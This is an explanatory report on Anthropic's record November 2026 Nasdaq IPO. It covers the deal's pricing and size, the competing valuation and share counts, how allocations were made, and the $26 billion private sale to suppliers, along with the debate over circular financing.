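# Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing: the deal, the finances, who controls the company, and the disputes

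## Anthropic, and how a company goes public

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange the next day under the symbol ANT. The base offering raised $81.3 billion. Extra shares brought that to $93.5 billion, and Anthropic (2026) reported a total of about $119.5 billion including a private sale to seven technology companies. The offering raised more than any previous initial public offering, or IPO. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with its own extra shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it*. Before 2026, the record was the $25.6 billion that the oil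 company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public, and it could be the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

### The company

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of the seven co-founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. The company trains large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. It sells access to these models under the name Claude.

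Anthropic sells much of that access to other businesses. On its website for the offering, the company said that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. About 250 of them pay more than $10 million a year, TechSpot reported, and Anthropic's customers include over half of the Fortune 500, the magazine's ranking of the largest American companies. These customers mostly pay by use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small pieces of text that its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders has separate chapters on a drug maker (Bristol Myers Squibb), a consultancy (Accenture) and an insurer (AIG).

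Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The company has added its own system of founders' votes and independent trustees, which leaves buyers of the new shares with little say over who sits on the board.

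### From confidential draft to first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. For a first sale, it files a Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company's finances, risks and governance for investors to read before they buy. The SEC's staff check the disclosure but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

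Anthropic took the first step on 1 June 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Confidential submission lets the regulator question a company about its accounts before competitors and reporters see them, and lets the company drop the plan quietly. Anthropic (2026) announced the submission the same day but disclosed almost nothing else, writing only that the draft "gives us the option to go public", depending on market conditions and other factors. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, advised readers to take that wording at face value, having seen many confidential filings "go nowhere at all".

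Anthropic's listing went ahead, but more slowly than some people close to it had expected. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, led briefings for investors that summer and avoided the question of what the company was worth. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the public filing could come as soon as the end of the month, but it did not come until 26 October.

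The public S-1 ran to more than 300 pages but left the figures for the sale blank. On the day the S-1 was published, Anthropic (2026) named the exchange and trading symbol and said it had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. The SEC has long expected companies that start with a confidential draft to publish the full document at least 15 days before they begin marketing the shares, so that investors have time to read it. Companies normally leave the price out at that stage because it would be out of date by the time of the sale. Anthropic began marketing exactly 15 days after publishing its S-1.

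Two amendments supplied most of what was missing. The first, on 2 November, added the results for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported. Some commentators had already accused the company of deliberately leaving these results out of the October filing. The results did suggest a possible motive, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found slower growth and a return to operating losses once the figures were public. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus written before the amendment, attributed the omission to timing. The October filing came 26 days after the quarter closed, which left very little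 time to prepare accounts to the standard required for an S-1. Anthropic published the results a week later, more than two weeks before anyone had to commit money, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than the accusation.

The second amendment, on 10 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic opened its roadshow the same day (Anthropic, 2026). A roadshow is a short period when a company's executives present the business to investors. Fund managers get meetings with the executives, and Anthropic also put a video on its website for everyone else. Meanwhile, the banks collect orders showing how many shares each investor would take and at what price.

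These banks are the underwriters. They market the shares, buy them from the company at a small discount and resell them to investors, keeping the discount as their fee. Anthropic hired 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

On 18 November, the SEC declared the registration effective, which made the sale lawful, and Anthropic and its underwriters set the offer price, the same price per share that all the first buyers pay. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, above the top of the price range. By then, investors had had the prospectus for 23 days, the third-quarter results for 16 days and an indication of the price for 8 days.

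Trading opened on 19 November. Anyone who bought ANT on the exchange that day paid the market price rather than the $83 offer price, and the money went to the seller, not to Anthropic. The shares closed at $97, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026), so an investor who had bought from the underwriters at the offer price was $14 a share ahead.

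The last step, the closing, took place on 20 November, when the underwriters paid and Anthropic delivered the shares. The private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers that is not registered with the SEC or open to the public, closed at the same time. In it, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought non-voting shares at the same $83 price.

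### Extra shares and locked shares

The closing also settled whether the underwriters would use the over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which accounts for the difference between the $81.3 billion of the base offering and the final $93.5 billion. The underwriters sell investors more shares than the 980 million in the base offering, here up to 147 million (15%) more, and so owe shares they do not have. If the market price has fallen below the offer price, they buy the shares on the exchange, which helps to hold the price up. If the price has risen, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use the option to buy new shares from the company at the offer price less their discount.

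Anthropic's underwriters had 30 days to decide whether to exercise their option to buy more shares. With the shares at $97, they exercised it in full within two days, and Anthropic received about $12.2 billion more, before fees. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out, the underwriters after that had no shortfall to cover by buying in the market, which removed one possible source of support for the price in the following weeks.

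Almost all the shares on sale were new. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion, about 2%, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised. After an IPO, employees and earlier investors usually face a lock-up, a period often lasting about six months when they can sell only some of their shares or none at all. This is meant to prevent a surge of old shares from exceeding the demand for new ones. It also means that the price in the early weeks is set by trading in a small part of the company. Anthropic's offering made up roughly a twelfth of its existing shares.

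### Two valuations at one price

News reports in November valued Anthropic at $1 trillion, $1.3 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and differences in the share price only partly explain the range. A basic valuation multiplies the share price by the number of existing shares. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares that could be created from employees' options and stock awards or from lenders' convertible notes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the price range, compared the two at $78 a share and got about $1 trillion on the basic count and about $1.4 trillion fully diluted.

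Anthropic's value can appear to fall when its share price has risen, if the first figure uses the fully diluted share count and the second uses the basic count. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing the news site Axios, put the company's fully diluted value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83. A day later, with the shares 17% higher, Bhuiyan gave the basic value, $1.3 trillion. The fully diluted value at $97 a share is around $1.75 trillion.

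### Five years of private money

Before the listing, Anthropic raised its capital from private investors. Mowshowitz put the total at $141 billion, of which the company still had $131 billion on hand. Some of the money came from backers such as Amazon through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when the company goes public.

Most of the growth in Anthropic's valuation came in about half a year. It rose more than fivefold, from $183 billion in December 2025, by Garfinkle's account, to $965 billion in May 2026. The May figure includes the $65 billion Anthropic raised that month in its Series H (investors label private funding rounds by letter), which was nearly half of all the money it had ever raised. The round also put Anthropic's valuation above that of OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March at $852 billion. Garfinkle wrote that demand for the May round was so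 strong that it raised worries about financial trickery by people offering access to the private shares.

The listing and the private placement together raised $117.6 billion before fees, more than four-fifths of what the company had collected in the previous five years.

### Why list at all

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and no immediate shortage of money, so its reasons for going public are not obvious. Its announcements, from the June notice to the closing, do not give any. Securities law restricts what a company may publish about an offering outside the prospectus, and the June notice went out under an SEC rule that allows only basic facts, so readers can infer little from the omission.

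The company made a broader case to investors. The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and raises the possibility of faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. In the roadshow video, Dario Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" if the company does its work well. He added, Inquisitr reported, that Anthropic has to manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business. These are reasons to build advanced AI, and for Anthropic to be the one building it, but they don't yet explain why the company should sell shares on Nasdaq.

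Anthropic's spending commitments suggest a reason for going public. The Associated Press reported that, by the amendment of 2 November, the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Its cash on hand would have covered that first year almost twice over, but is less than a sixth of the total. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest, and a listed company can raise more money on the market if revenue falls short. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to use Claude to help build its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Building those successors takes a great deal of computing power.

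In June, Anthropic chose to publicize a filing that it could have kept private. Garfinkle thought it had a second motive, which was to go public before OpenAI, because OpenAI might then find fewer buyers for its shares. This was her own impression, and no one at Anthropic has confirmed it. If Anthropic did want to list first, it succeeded, since by August OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing.

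## How the price and size of the offering were set

Anthropic's first published terms would not have broken SpaceX's record. On 10 November, a day after sending its bankers a different set of figures and then withdrawing them, the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Those shares would have been worth $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. With all 123.75 million shares in the over-allotment option included, the total at the top price would have been $74.0 billion, less than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June before counting its own extra shares. On 18 November, Anthropic and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83.

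### From a range to a price

The orders banks collect during a roadshow show them roughly how many shares investors would buy at each price, with more demand at $70 than at $78. If orders at the top of the range far exceed the supply, the company can raise the price, sell more shares, or do both. Raising the price brings in more money without giving up any more of the company. Selling more shares dilutes the existing owners, but it also meets some of the demand that would otherwise push the price up once trading starts.

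Two days after the roadshow opened, investors had asked for about six times the shares available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace*, reported that orders were close to seven times the supply by Sunday 15 November, ahead of SpaceX's pace. On Tuesday 17 November, people familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that investors should expect a price at the top of the range or above it. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, relayed this and also reported several orders of $10 billion or more. The banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. New York time that day.

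Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the same Tuesday, still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each on its cover. Anyone relying on the prospectus alone would have learned of the higher price and larger sale only on Wednesday evening, when Anthropic announced both. The company registered the added shares under an SEC rule that allows a short second filing, which takes effect as soon as it is filed.

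At the top of the first price range, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion. It raised $81.3 billion, $17.0 billion more, mostly because it included more shares. The 155 million added shares brought in $12.9 billion at $83 each, and pricing the original 825 million shares $5 above the top of that range brought in the other $4.1 billion.

### What $500 billion of orders meant

By the afternoon of 18 November, orders had reached nearly $500 billion, about $400 billion from institutions such as pension funds and fund managers and close to $100 billion from individuals. The total was almost eight times the original offering of up to $64.35 billion, which is the comparison used in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026). It was about six times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic and its founders actually sold.

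Neither multiple measures how much stock people wanted to own. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, calls oversubscription largely an "underwriter-manufactured marketing statistic". The banks choose the size of the offering, help to set the price, collect the orders, decide who gets shares and then leak the result. Investors ask for more stock than they want because their orders are not binding and they expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for. Kedrosky once put in an order for the whole of Facebook's IPO. Reports of high demand also lead investors to inflate their orders further. A fund manager who wants $1 billion of stock and reads that orders are six times the supply has good reason to ask for $6 billion, and the next reported multiple will include the extra $5 billion.

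Kedrosky's extreme example is Unitree, a Chinese robot maker that listed in August 2026. Individual investors ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. The stock opened at nearly five times the offer price, then fell 46% from its opening high within a week, so people who bought on the exchange lost money. But it was still trading at nearly four times the offer price, so investors were right to order at that price. The orders were a poor guide to the market price a week later, but a better sign that the offer price was low.

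Ehsan agrees that fund managers pad their orders and looks instead at what the banks did. Underwriters usually raise both the size and the price only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. This is better evidence than the order total because, if investors had withdrawn their orders, the banks would have been left holding stock at a price they had just helped to raise.

Investors had placed orders for almost eight times the number of shares originally offered, but the banks set the price only 6% above the top of the range. They may have doubted that many of these orders reflected real demand, or they may have held the price down so that the first buyers would make a gain. The first-day close of $97 fits the second explanation better, though both could be true.

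### Who got shares

When orders exceed supply, the underwriters and the company can choose who gets shares instead of cutting every order in proportion. About 1,200 institutions applied and more than half received nothing, according to Economía Digital's *Anthropic se estrena por todo lo alto* (2026). 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, compared this with SpaceX's offering, in which about a third of the investors who placed orders received no shares.

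Most of the shares went to American investors, and many foreign orders went unfilled. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at La Financière de l'Echiquier in France, said that the great majority of European investors received no shares. He added that Europeans usually find it hard to get shares in American IPOs, and harder when a deal is this popular.

Fewer than 600 institutions received shares. Even if individuals took the full fifth of the offering that Anthropic had set aside for them, about $65 billion of the base offering remained for these institutions, an average of more than $100 million each. The average doesn't show how the banks divided the stock, and investors who had ordered $10 billion presumably did not receive the same amount as everyone else.

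In October, Anthropic was already considering selling up to 20% of the offering to individuals. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) quoted an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who described their money as "less sensitive to price". That is useful to a seller because someone who uses Claude every day and wants to own a piece of the company may hardly notice the extra $5, even if a fund manager with a valuation model might drop out at $83. Ehsan reported that the final ceiling for individuals was 20%, with the shares sold through brokers. That would be at most 196 million shares of the base offering, worth $16.3 billion, against orders of nearly $100 billion. Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives the share that individuals received.

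The brokers gave small allocations to many customers. Steven Quirk, chief brokerage officer of the trading app Robinhood, said that demand had far exceeded the app's allocation but that every customer who wanted Anthropic shares got at least one, 中财网 reported. Individuals in Europe could also apply, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), so some of them may have received shares that professional fund managers in the same city could not get.

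### The seven sellers

The seven co-founders sold all 23,648,646 of the shares that came from existing holders. Ehsan reports that each founder sold 3.38 million shares, and the total divides exactly by seven, into 3,378,378 each. At $74, the middle of the first price range, each founder's shares were worth within $30 of $250 million. The founders seem to have chosen a dollar amount first and then calculated the number of shares.

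This also explains why Dina put the founders' sale at $1.75 billion on 12 November and Ehsan put it at $1.96 billion a week later, although the number of shares had not changed. At $83, each founder's block was worth about $280 million. The company supplied all of the 155 million shares added to the offering and the 147 million shares in the over-allotment option. No other employee and no outside investor sold shares in the IPO.

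### Seven totals for one sale

Reports of how much the offering raised differ by up to $40 billion, but nearly all are accurate for what they count. On the evening of the pricing, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave a total of about $79.4 billion, which excludes the founders' shares. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) included them and gave $81 billion. Other totals add the over-allotment shares, the $26.0 billion private sale, or both.

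| Total | What it counts, at $83 a share | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | Anthropic's 956.4 million shares in the base offering | Oreskovic |
| $81.3 billion | All 980 million shares in the base offering, including the founders' | Krudy, Ehsan |
| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's shares, including the 147 million extra | Anthropic; Oreskovic, as $92 billion |
| $93.5 billion | All 1.127 billion shares in the IPO | Anthropic |
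| $107.3 billion | The base offering and the private sale | 中财网 |
| $117.6 billion | Anthropic's shares, the extra shares and the private sale | Oreskovic, as $118 billion |
| $119.5 billion | Everything, including the founders' shares | Anthropic |

Anthropic received $117.6 billion from the offering, less fees. The $119.5 billion in its closing statement is the value of all the stock sold, and almost $2.0 billion of that went to the founders.

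### Was it the largest IPO ever?

Anthropic's offering was about 8% larger than SpaceX's on a like-for-like basis, though some press comparisons were not like for like. Each company gave its underwriters an option over 15% more shares, so the margin is the same with or without those shares. Without them, Anthropic's total was $81.3 billion and SpaceX's was $75 billion. With them, the totals were $93.5 billion and $86.25 billion. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, takes the $86.25 billion figure from SpaceX's final prospectus. Ehsan gives a slightly lower figure of $85.7 billion, which would widen Anthropic's lead a little.

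Counting only the stock that Anthropic itself sold in the base offering, as Oreskovic did, cuts the lead over SpaceX's $75 billion to about 6%. Anthropic's totals of $107.3 billion and $119.5 billion are not directly comparable with SpaceX's, because they include shares that the public could not buy. The Straits Times had a similar problem when it described the sale on 12 November as potentially the biggest ever. The IPO was then worth at most $64.4 billion, and the package reached $90.4 billion only with the private sale included.

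Selling more shares secured the record. If Anthropic had sold only 825 million shares at $83, the base offering would have raised $68.5 billion, well short of what SpaceX raised. Selling 980 million shares at the old top price of $78 would have raised $76.4 billion, still more than SpaceX.

Saudi Aramco's 2019 offering was far smaller on either basis. It raised $25.6 billion, or $29.4 billion after its underwriters used their own option to buy extra shares. Anthropic raised a little over three times as much, and inflation since then accounts for only a small part of the difference.

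### The share count behind $1.5 trillion

The price range was published without a valuation, so reporters calculated their own. By midday on 10 November, the valuations in headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) wrote in *How to Read an AI Headline* that the filing supports each of these figures, but that each depends on a share count the headline leaves out.

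Bot Mutiny found in the filing that 13,086,672,593 shares would be outstanding after the offering. At the $74 midpoint they are worth $968 billion, the lowest figure. That count excludes 1.77 billion shares that employees can buy by exercising options and 1.07 billion that they will receive as stock awards if they stay long enough. Including these brings the total to 15.93 billion. The highest figure, $1.405 trillion, requires still more shares, about 18 billion at the top price of $78. At $83, 18 billion shares are worth the $1.5 trillion that most reports gave after the pricing.

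| Shares counted | Value at $78 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.09 billion outstanding | $1.02 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| 15.93 billion, with options and stock awards | $1.24 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| About 18 billion, implied by the highest headlines | $1.40 trillion | $1.50 trillion |

The value therefore rose from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion because the price was higher, while the number of shares stayed much the same. The gap between the second and third rows is harder to explain. It arises partly because the count of 10 November predates the 155 million shares added at the pricing and the 147 million in the over-allotment option. Including those shares adds $25 billion and brings the value with options and awards to about $1.35 trillion. That still leaves roughly 1.8 billion shares unaccounted for, worth $150 billion, which is more than the IPO and the private sale raised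 together.

Employee stock does not close the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) took its numbers from the final prospectus, which gives exactly the same share counts for the options and the main block of awards as the filing of 10 November. Accounting for what employees have to pay to exercise their options, an average of $2.91 a share or about $5.2 billion in all, would make the gap slightly wider.

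The private sale could explain a little more of the $1.5 trillion. Bot Mutiny could not confirm whether the 13.09 billion shares include those sold privately. If they don't, the private sale adds 313 million shares and $26 billion. The remainder, at least $120 billion, may be stock that lenders could still obtain by converting their notes. This would apply only to notes that convert after the listing, because any that converted at the listing should already be in the 13.09 billion. Neither Bot Mutiny's figures nor EconoTimes' include a share count for such notes, so those figures leave the last part of the $1.5 trillion unexplained.

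The change in Anthropic's valuation since its May fundraising, when investors valued it at $965 billion, also depends on which share count is used. Private investors normally quote valuations on a fully diluted basis. If the May figure did too, the middle of the November range implied a rise of more than a third, to about $1.33 trillion, using the 18 billion shares behind the headline valuations. On the basic count, the midpoint was $968 billion, almost the same as in May.

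SpaceX's listing remains the larger of the two by company value. Its final prospectus in June implied a value of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That exceeds both Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation and the $1.1 trillion that Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth at the offer price, whether or not the SpaceX figure is fully diluted.

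## The $26 billion private sale to chip makers and technology companies

More than a fifth of the money Anthropic raised in November came from companies with a business interest in its spending. On 20 November, as the IPO closed, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 shares of non-voting Class N stock to seven technology companies for about $26.0 billion. Five of the seven already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic plans to spend much of the money on chips and computing capacity, so critics asked whether the suppliers were paying for their own sales.

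### Who bought, and on what terms

Each buyer had committed to spend a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the IPO set. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports that the seven buyers received 38 million fewer shares at the IPO price of $83 than they would have at $74, the middle of the first price range. Together they bought 2.4% of the company.

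| Buyer | Paid | Class N shares | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Rents it computing capacity, resells Claude, sells the rival Gemini models |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Designs AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | Supplies chips under an agreement of July 2026 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Leases it computing equipment and offers to lend it part of the rent |
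| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Rents it computing capacity, resells Claude |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Makes the fast memory that AI chips need |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Its parent, TSMC, manufactures AI chips |

American law lets a company sell shares without registering them if it sells only to a small group of buyers who can judge the investment for themselves. In the IPO, these companies would have competed with other investors for shares. The private sale guaranteed each of them its full amount and brought Anthropic a fixed sum. It also saved Anthropic about $176 million in fees, because the underwriters kept about 56 cents on every share sold in the IPO and nothing on the shares sold privately. The private sale could go ahead only if the IPO closed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion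 Placement* (2026), but Anthropic could have completed the IPO without it.

The buyers did not have to sign a lock-up, but their shares are unregistered. SEC rules normally require holders of such shares to wait six months before selling them on an exchange, in this case until about 20 May 2027. The shares' lack of voting rights should not reduce their resale price much, because under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer.

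Much of the $26.0 billion was money that suppliers had already promised. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, traced $12.5 billion of it to earlier agreements. Before the sale, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion if it met certain conditions, and Google's purchase cut that to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received its chips and put them to use, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that total. Nvidia had disclosed in late 2025 that it might invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infer that its November purchase was connected to that plan. If they are right, at most $3.5 billion of the sale was new money. For the rest, Anthropic got the cash sooner, and in Google's and AMD's case without having to meet the remaining conditions.

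### Amazon and Google

Amazon took no part in the private sale, yet it owns more of Anthropic than any of the seven buyers. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the shares and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The underwriters' extra shares then reduced the two companies' combined stake from 28.1% to 27.8%. At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including Google's November purchase, so their combined gain on paper was close to $260 billion.

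Amazon could end up with much more. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that in 2023 and 2024 Amazon bought notes that convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. Cape Fear Advisors put the principal at $6.2 billion and the number of shares at 1.84 billion, worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. Amazon converted notes into only 293 million of these shares at the IPO, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12% and it chose not to waive the cap. (Amazon owns 14.6% of the outstanding shares, so the cap presumably uses a wider count, since its 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.1 billion.) The remaining notes can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap. If Amazon converted them all, it would own 23.6% of the company.

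These notes also help explain the $1.5 trillion valuation. Cape Fear Advisors counted every share that Anthropic has issued or could have to issue and got 18.14 billion, worth $1.51 trillion at $83 each. This total is about 4.9 billion more than the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering. Amazon's unconverted notes account for 1.55 billion of the difference, or $128 billion, and most of the rest comes from employees' options and stock awards.

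Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that both companies and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as Dina reported. From January to September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through the three companies' cloud services, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic also warned that they may put their own need for computing power, or that of rival AI developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told the news site Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

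These companies still have some influence over Anthropic, even though their shares carry no votes. Zinner points out that the supply and loan contracts set when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a rent payment. The contracts contain no evidence that a supplier has used its position to pressure Anthropic.

### How the money could go in a circle

In October Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, warned that suppliers and customers were financing the AI boom in a loop and that Anthropic's listing would pass the risk to ordinary investors (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*). The concern is that a supplier can buy shares in its customer, receive the money back as payment for its products, and report both higher sales and a profit on the shares.

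Google's purchase shows how this could work. On 20 November, Google paid Anthropic $10.0 billion for new shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Spread evenly, that is about $1.4 billion a month, so Google's $10.0 billion would cover roughly seven months of payments. The real payments are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic can spend Google's money on anything it likes. Google records Anthropic's payments as revenue when it provides the computing power.

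After those seven months, Google would have its $10.0 billion back, less the cost of running the data centers. It would also have reported $10.0 billion of sales, and it would still own the shares. In effect, it would have traded computing power for a stake in Anthropic. That is a good trade if Anthropic prospers, but if Anthropic fails, Google will have spent money on chips and electricity to earn revenue that came from its own investment.

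Changes in the share price can also affect Google's profit, regardless of how much computing power Google sells. When ANT closed at $97 on its first day, Google's whole stake was worth about $25 billion more than at the offer price. By the next day's close of $88.91, that gain had fallen to about $10.5 billion.

The economist Dean Baker makes this argument about both companies in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026). He attributes about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 to the rising value of its Anthropic holdings. Amazon's shares cost about 21 times its reported earnings, but close to 40 times the profit from its operations. Baker also says that other investors took Amazon's and Google's investments as a vote of confidence and put their own money into Anthropic, which spends some of it on the two companies' computing services.

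Until the listing, these gains were also based on estimates. Amazon valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found this $15.7 billion difference by comparing the two companies' filings. Both companies can now use a market price instead of an estimate.

Broadcom's arrangement is more directly circular than Google's, since the money never has to leave Broadcom. Anthropic can pay part of its chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later), which carry 9% interest in normal conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract forbids Broadcom from paying out any of this loan in cash.

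### Who pays in the end

Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. Carmakers lend money to drivers, and few people call those sales fake as long as the drivers keep up the payments. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent heavily to new telecom companies, and lost billions when many of them failed. Baker accepts that there is nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising startup that is also its customer. The important question is whether the customer can eventually pay with money it has earned.

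The price of the November sale also counts in the suppliers' favor. In a private funding round, an investor that already holds a large stake may gain from agreeing to a high price, because it raises the value of that stake. In November the suppliers paid the same $83 as the public, and outside investors bought $93.5 billion of stock at that price. But the suppliers had agreed to accept whatever price the IPO produced, so their purchases are not separate evidence that Anthropic was worth that much.

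The suppliers' investments are also small compared with what Anthropic has promised to pay them. Google's $33 billion is about 27% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Amazon's $18 billion is about 16% of the $110 billion or more that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon by April 2036. Even if Anthropic spent all of the invested money on these commitments, it would need other sources for most of the spending.

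So far, most of the money for Anthropic's computing bills seems to have come from customers. Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and had used up only about $10 billion of all the money it had ever raised. If it had been paying its computing bills mainly with its suppliers' investments, it would have used up far more. This is good evidence of how Anthropic has paid its bills in the past, but its largest bills are still to come.

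Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. Without any growth, revenue would therefore almost cover those commitments but leave nothing for salaries and other costs. The bills after that are much larger. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *앤트로픽, 현금 2,127억 달러 확보해도 2030년까지 컴퓨팅 대금 절반 못 채운다*, calculated that $212.7 billion of cash would pay for less than half of Anthropic's computing through 2030. Anthropic enlarged the IPO a few hours later, so it now has somewhat more cash.

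The 44% of revenue that comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft complicates the comparison. Most of it is presumably other businesses' money, which the cloud companies pass on. But the three also buy Claude for their own use, and whatever they spend on that comes from investors.

If customers are really paying for the growth, Anthropic's revenue should keep pace with its computing bills. The company should also need little of the funding that suppliers still offer, which includes $10 billion from Google, up to $2.5 billion from AMD, and the Broadcom notes. Heavy use of the Broadcom notes would be a particularly bad sign, because a company with well over $200 billion in cash has little reason to borrow at 9% unless it expects to run short. It would also be worrying if each large new chip order came with a new investment from the seller.

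Google's contract lets it make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. If Anthropic had to meet those targets to get the money, each payment would be a sign that customers were buying. But Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy of the contract, and the November purchase gave it $10 billion without further conditions.

The suppliers' filings may not help much either. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen business relationships. Both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-center company Nscale. Nvidia, which had just agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, had not named Anthropic in any of its 2026 filings.

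## Anthropic's dealings with its banks

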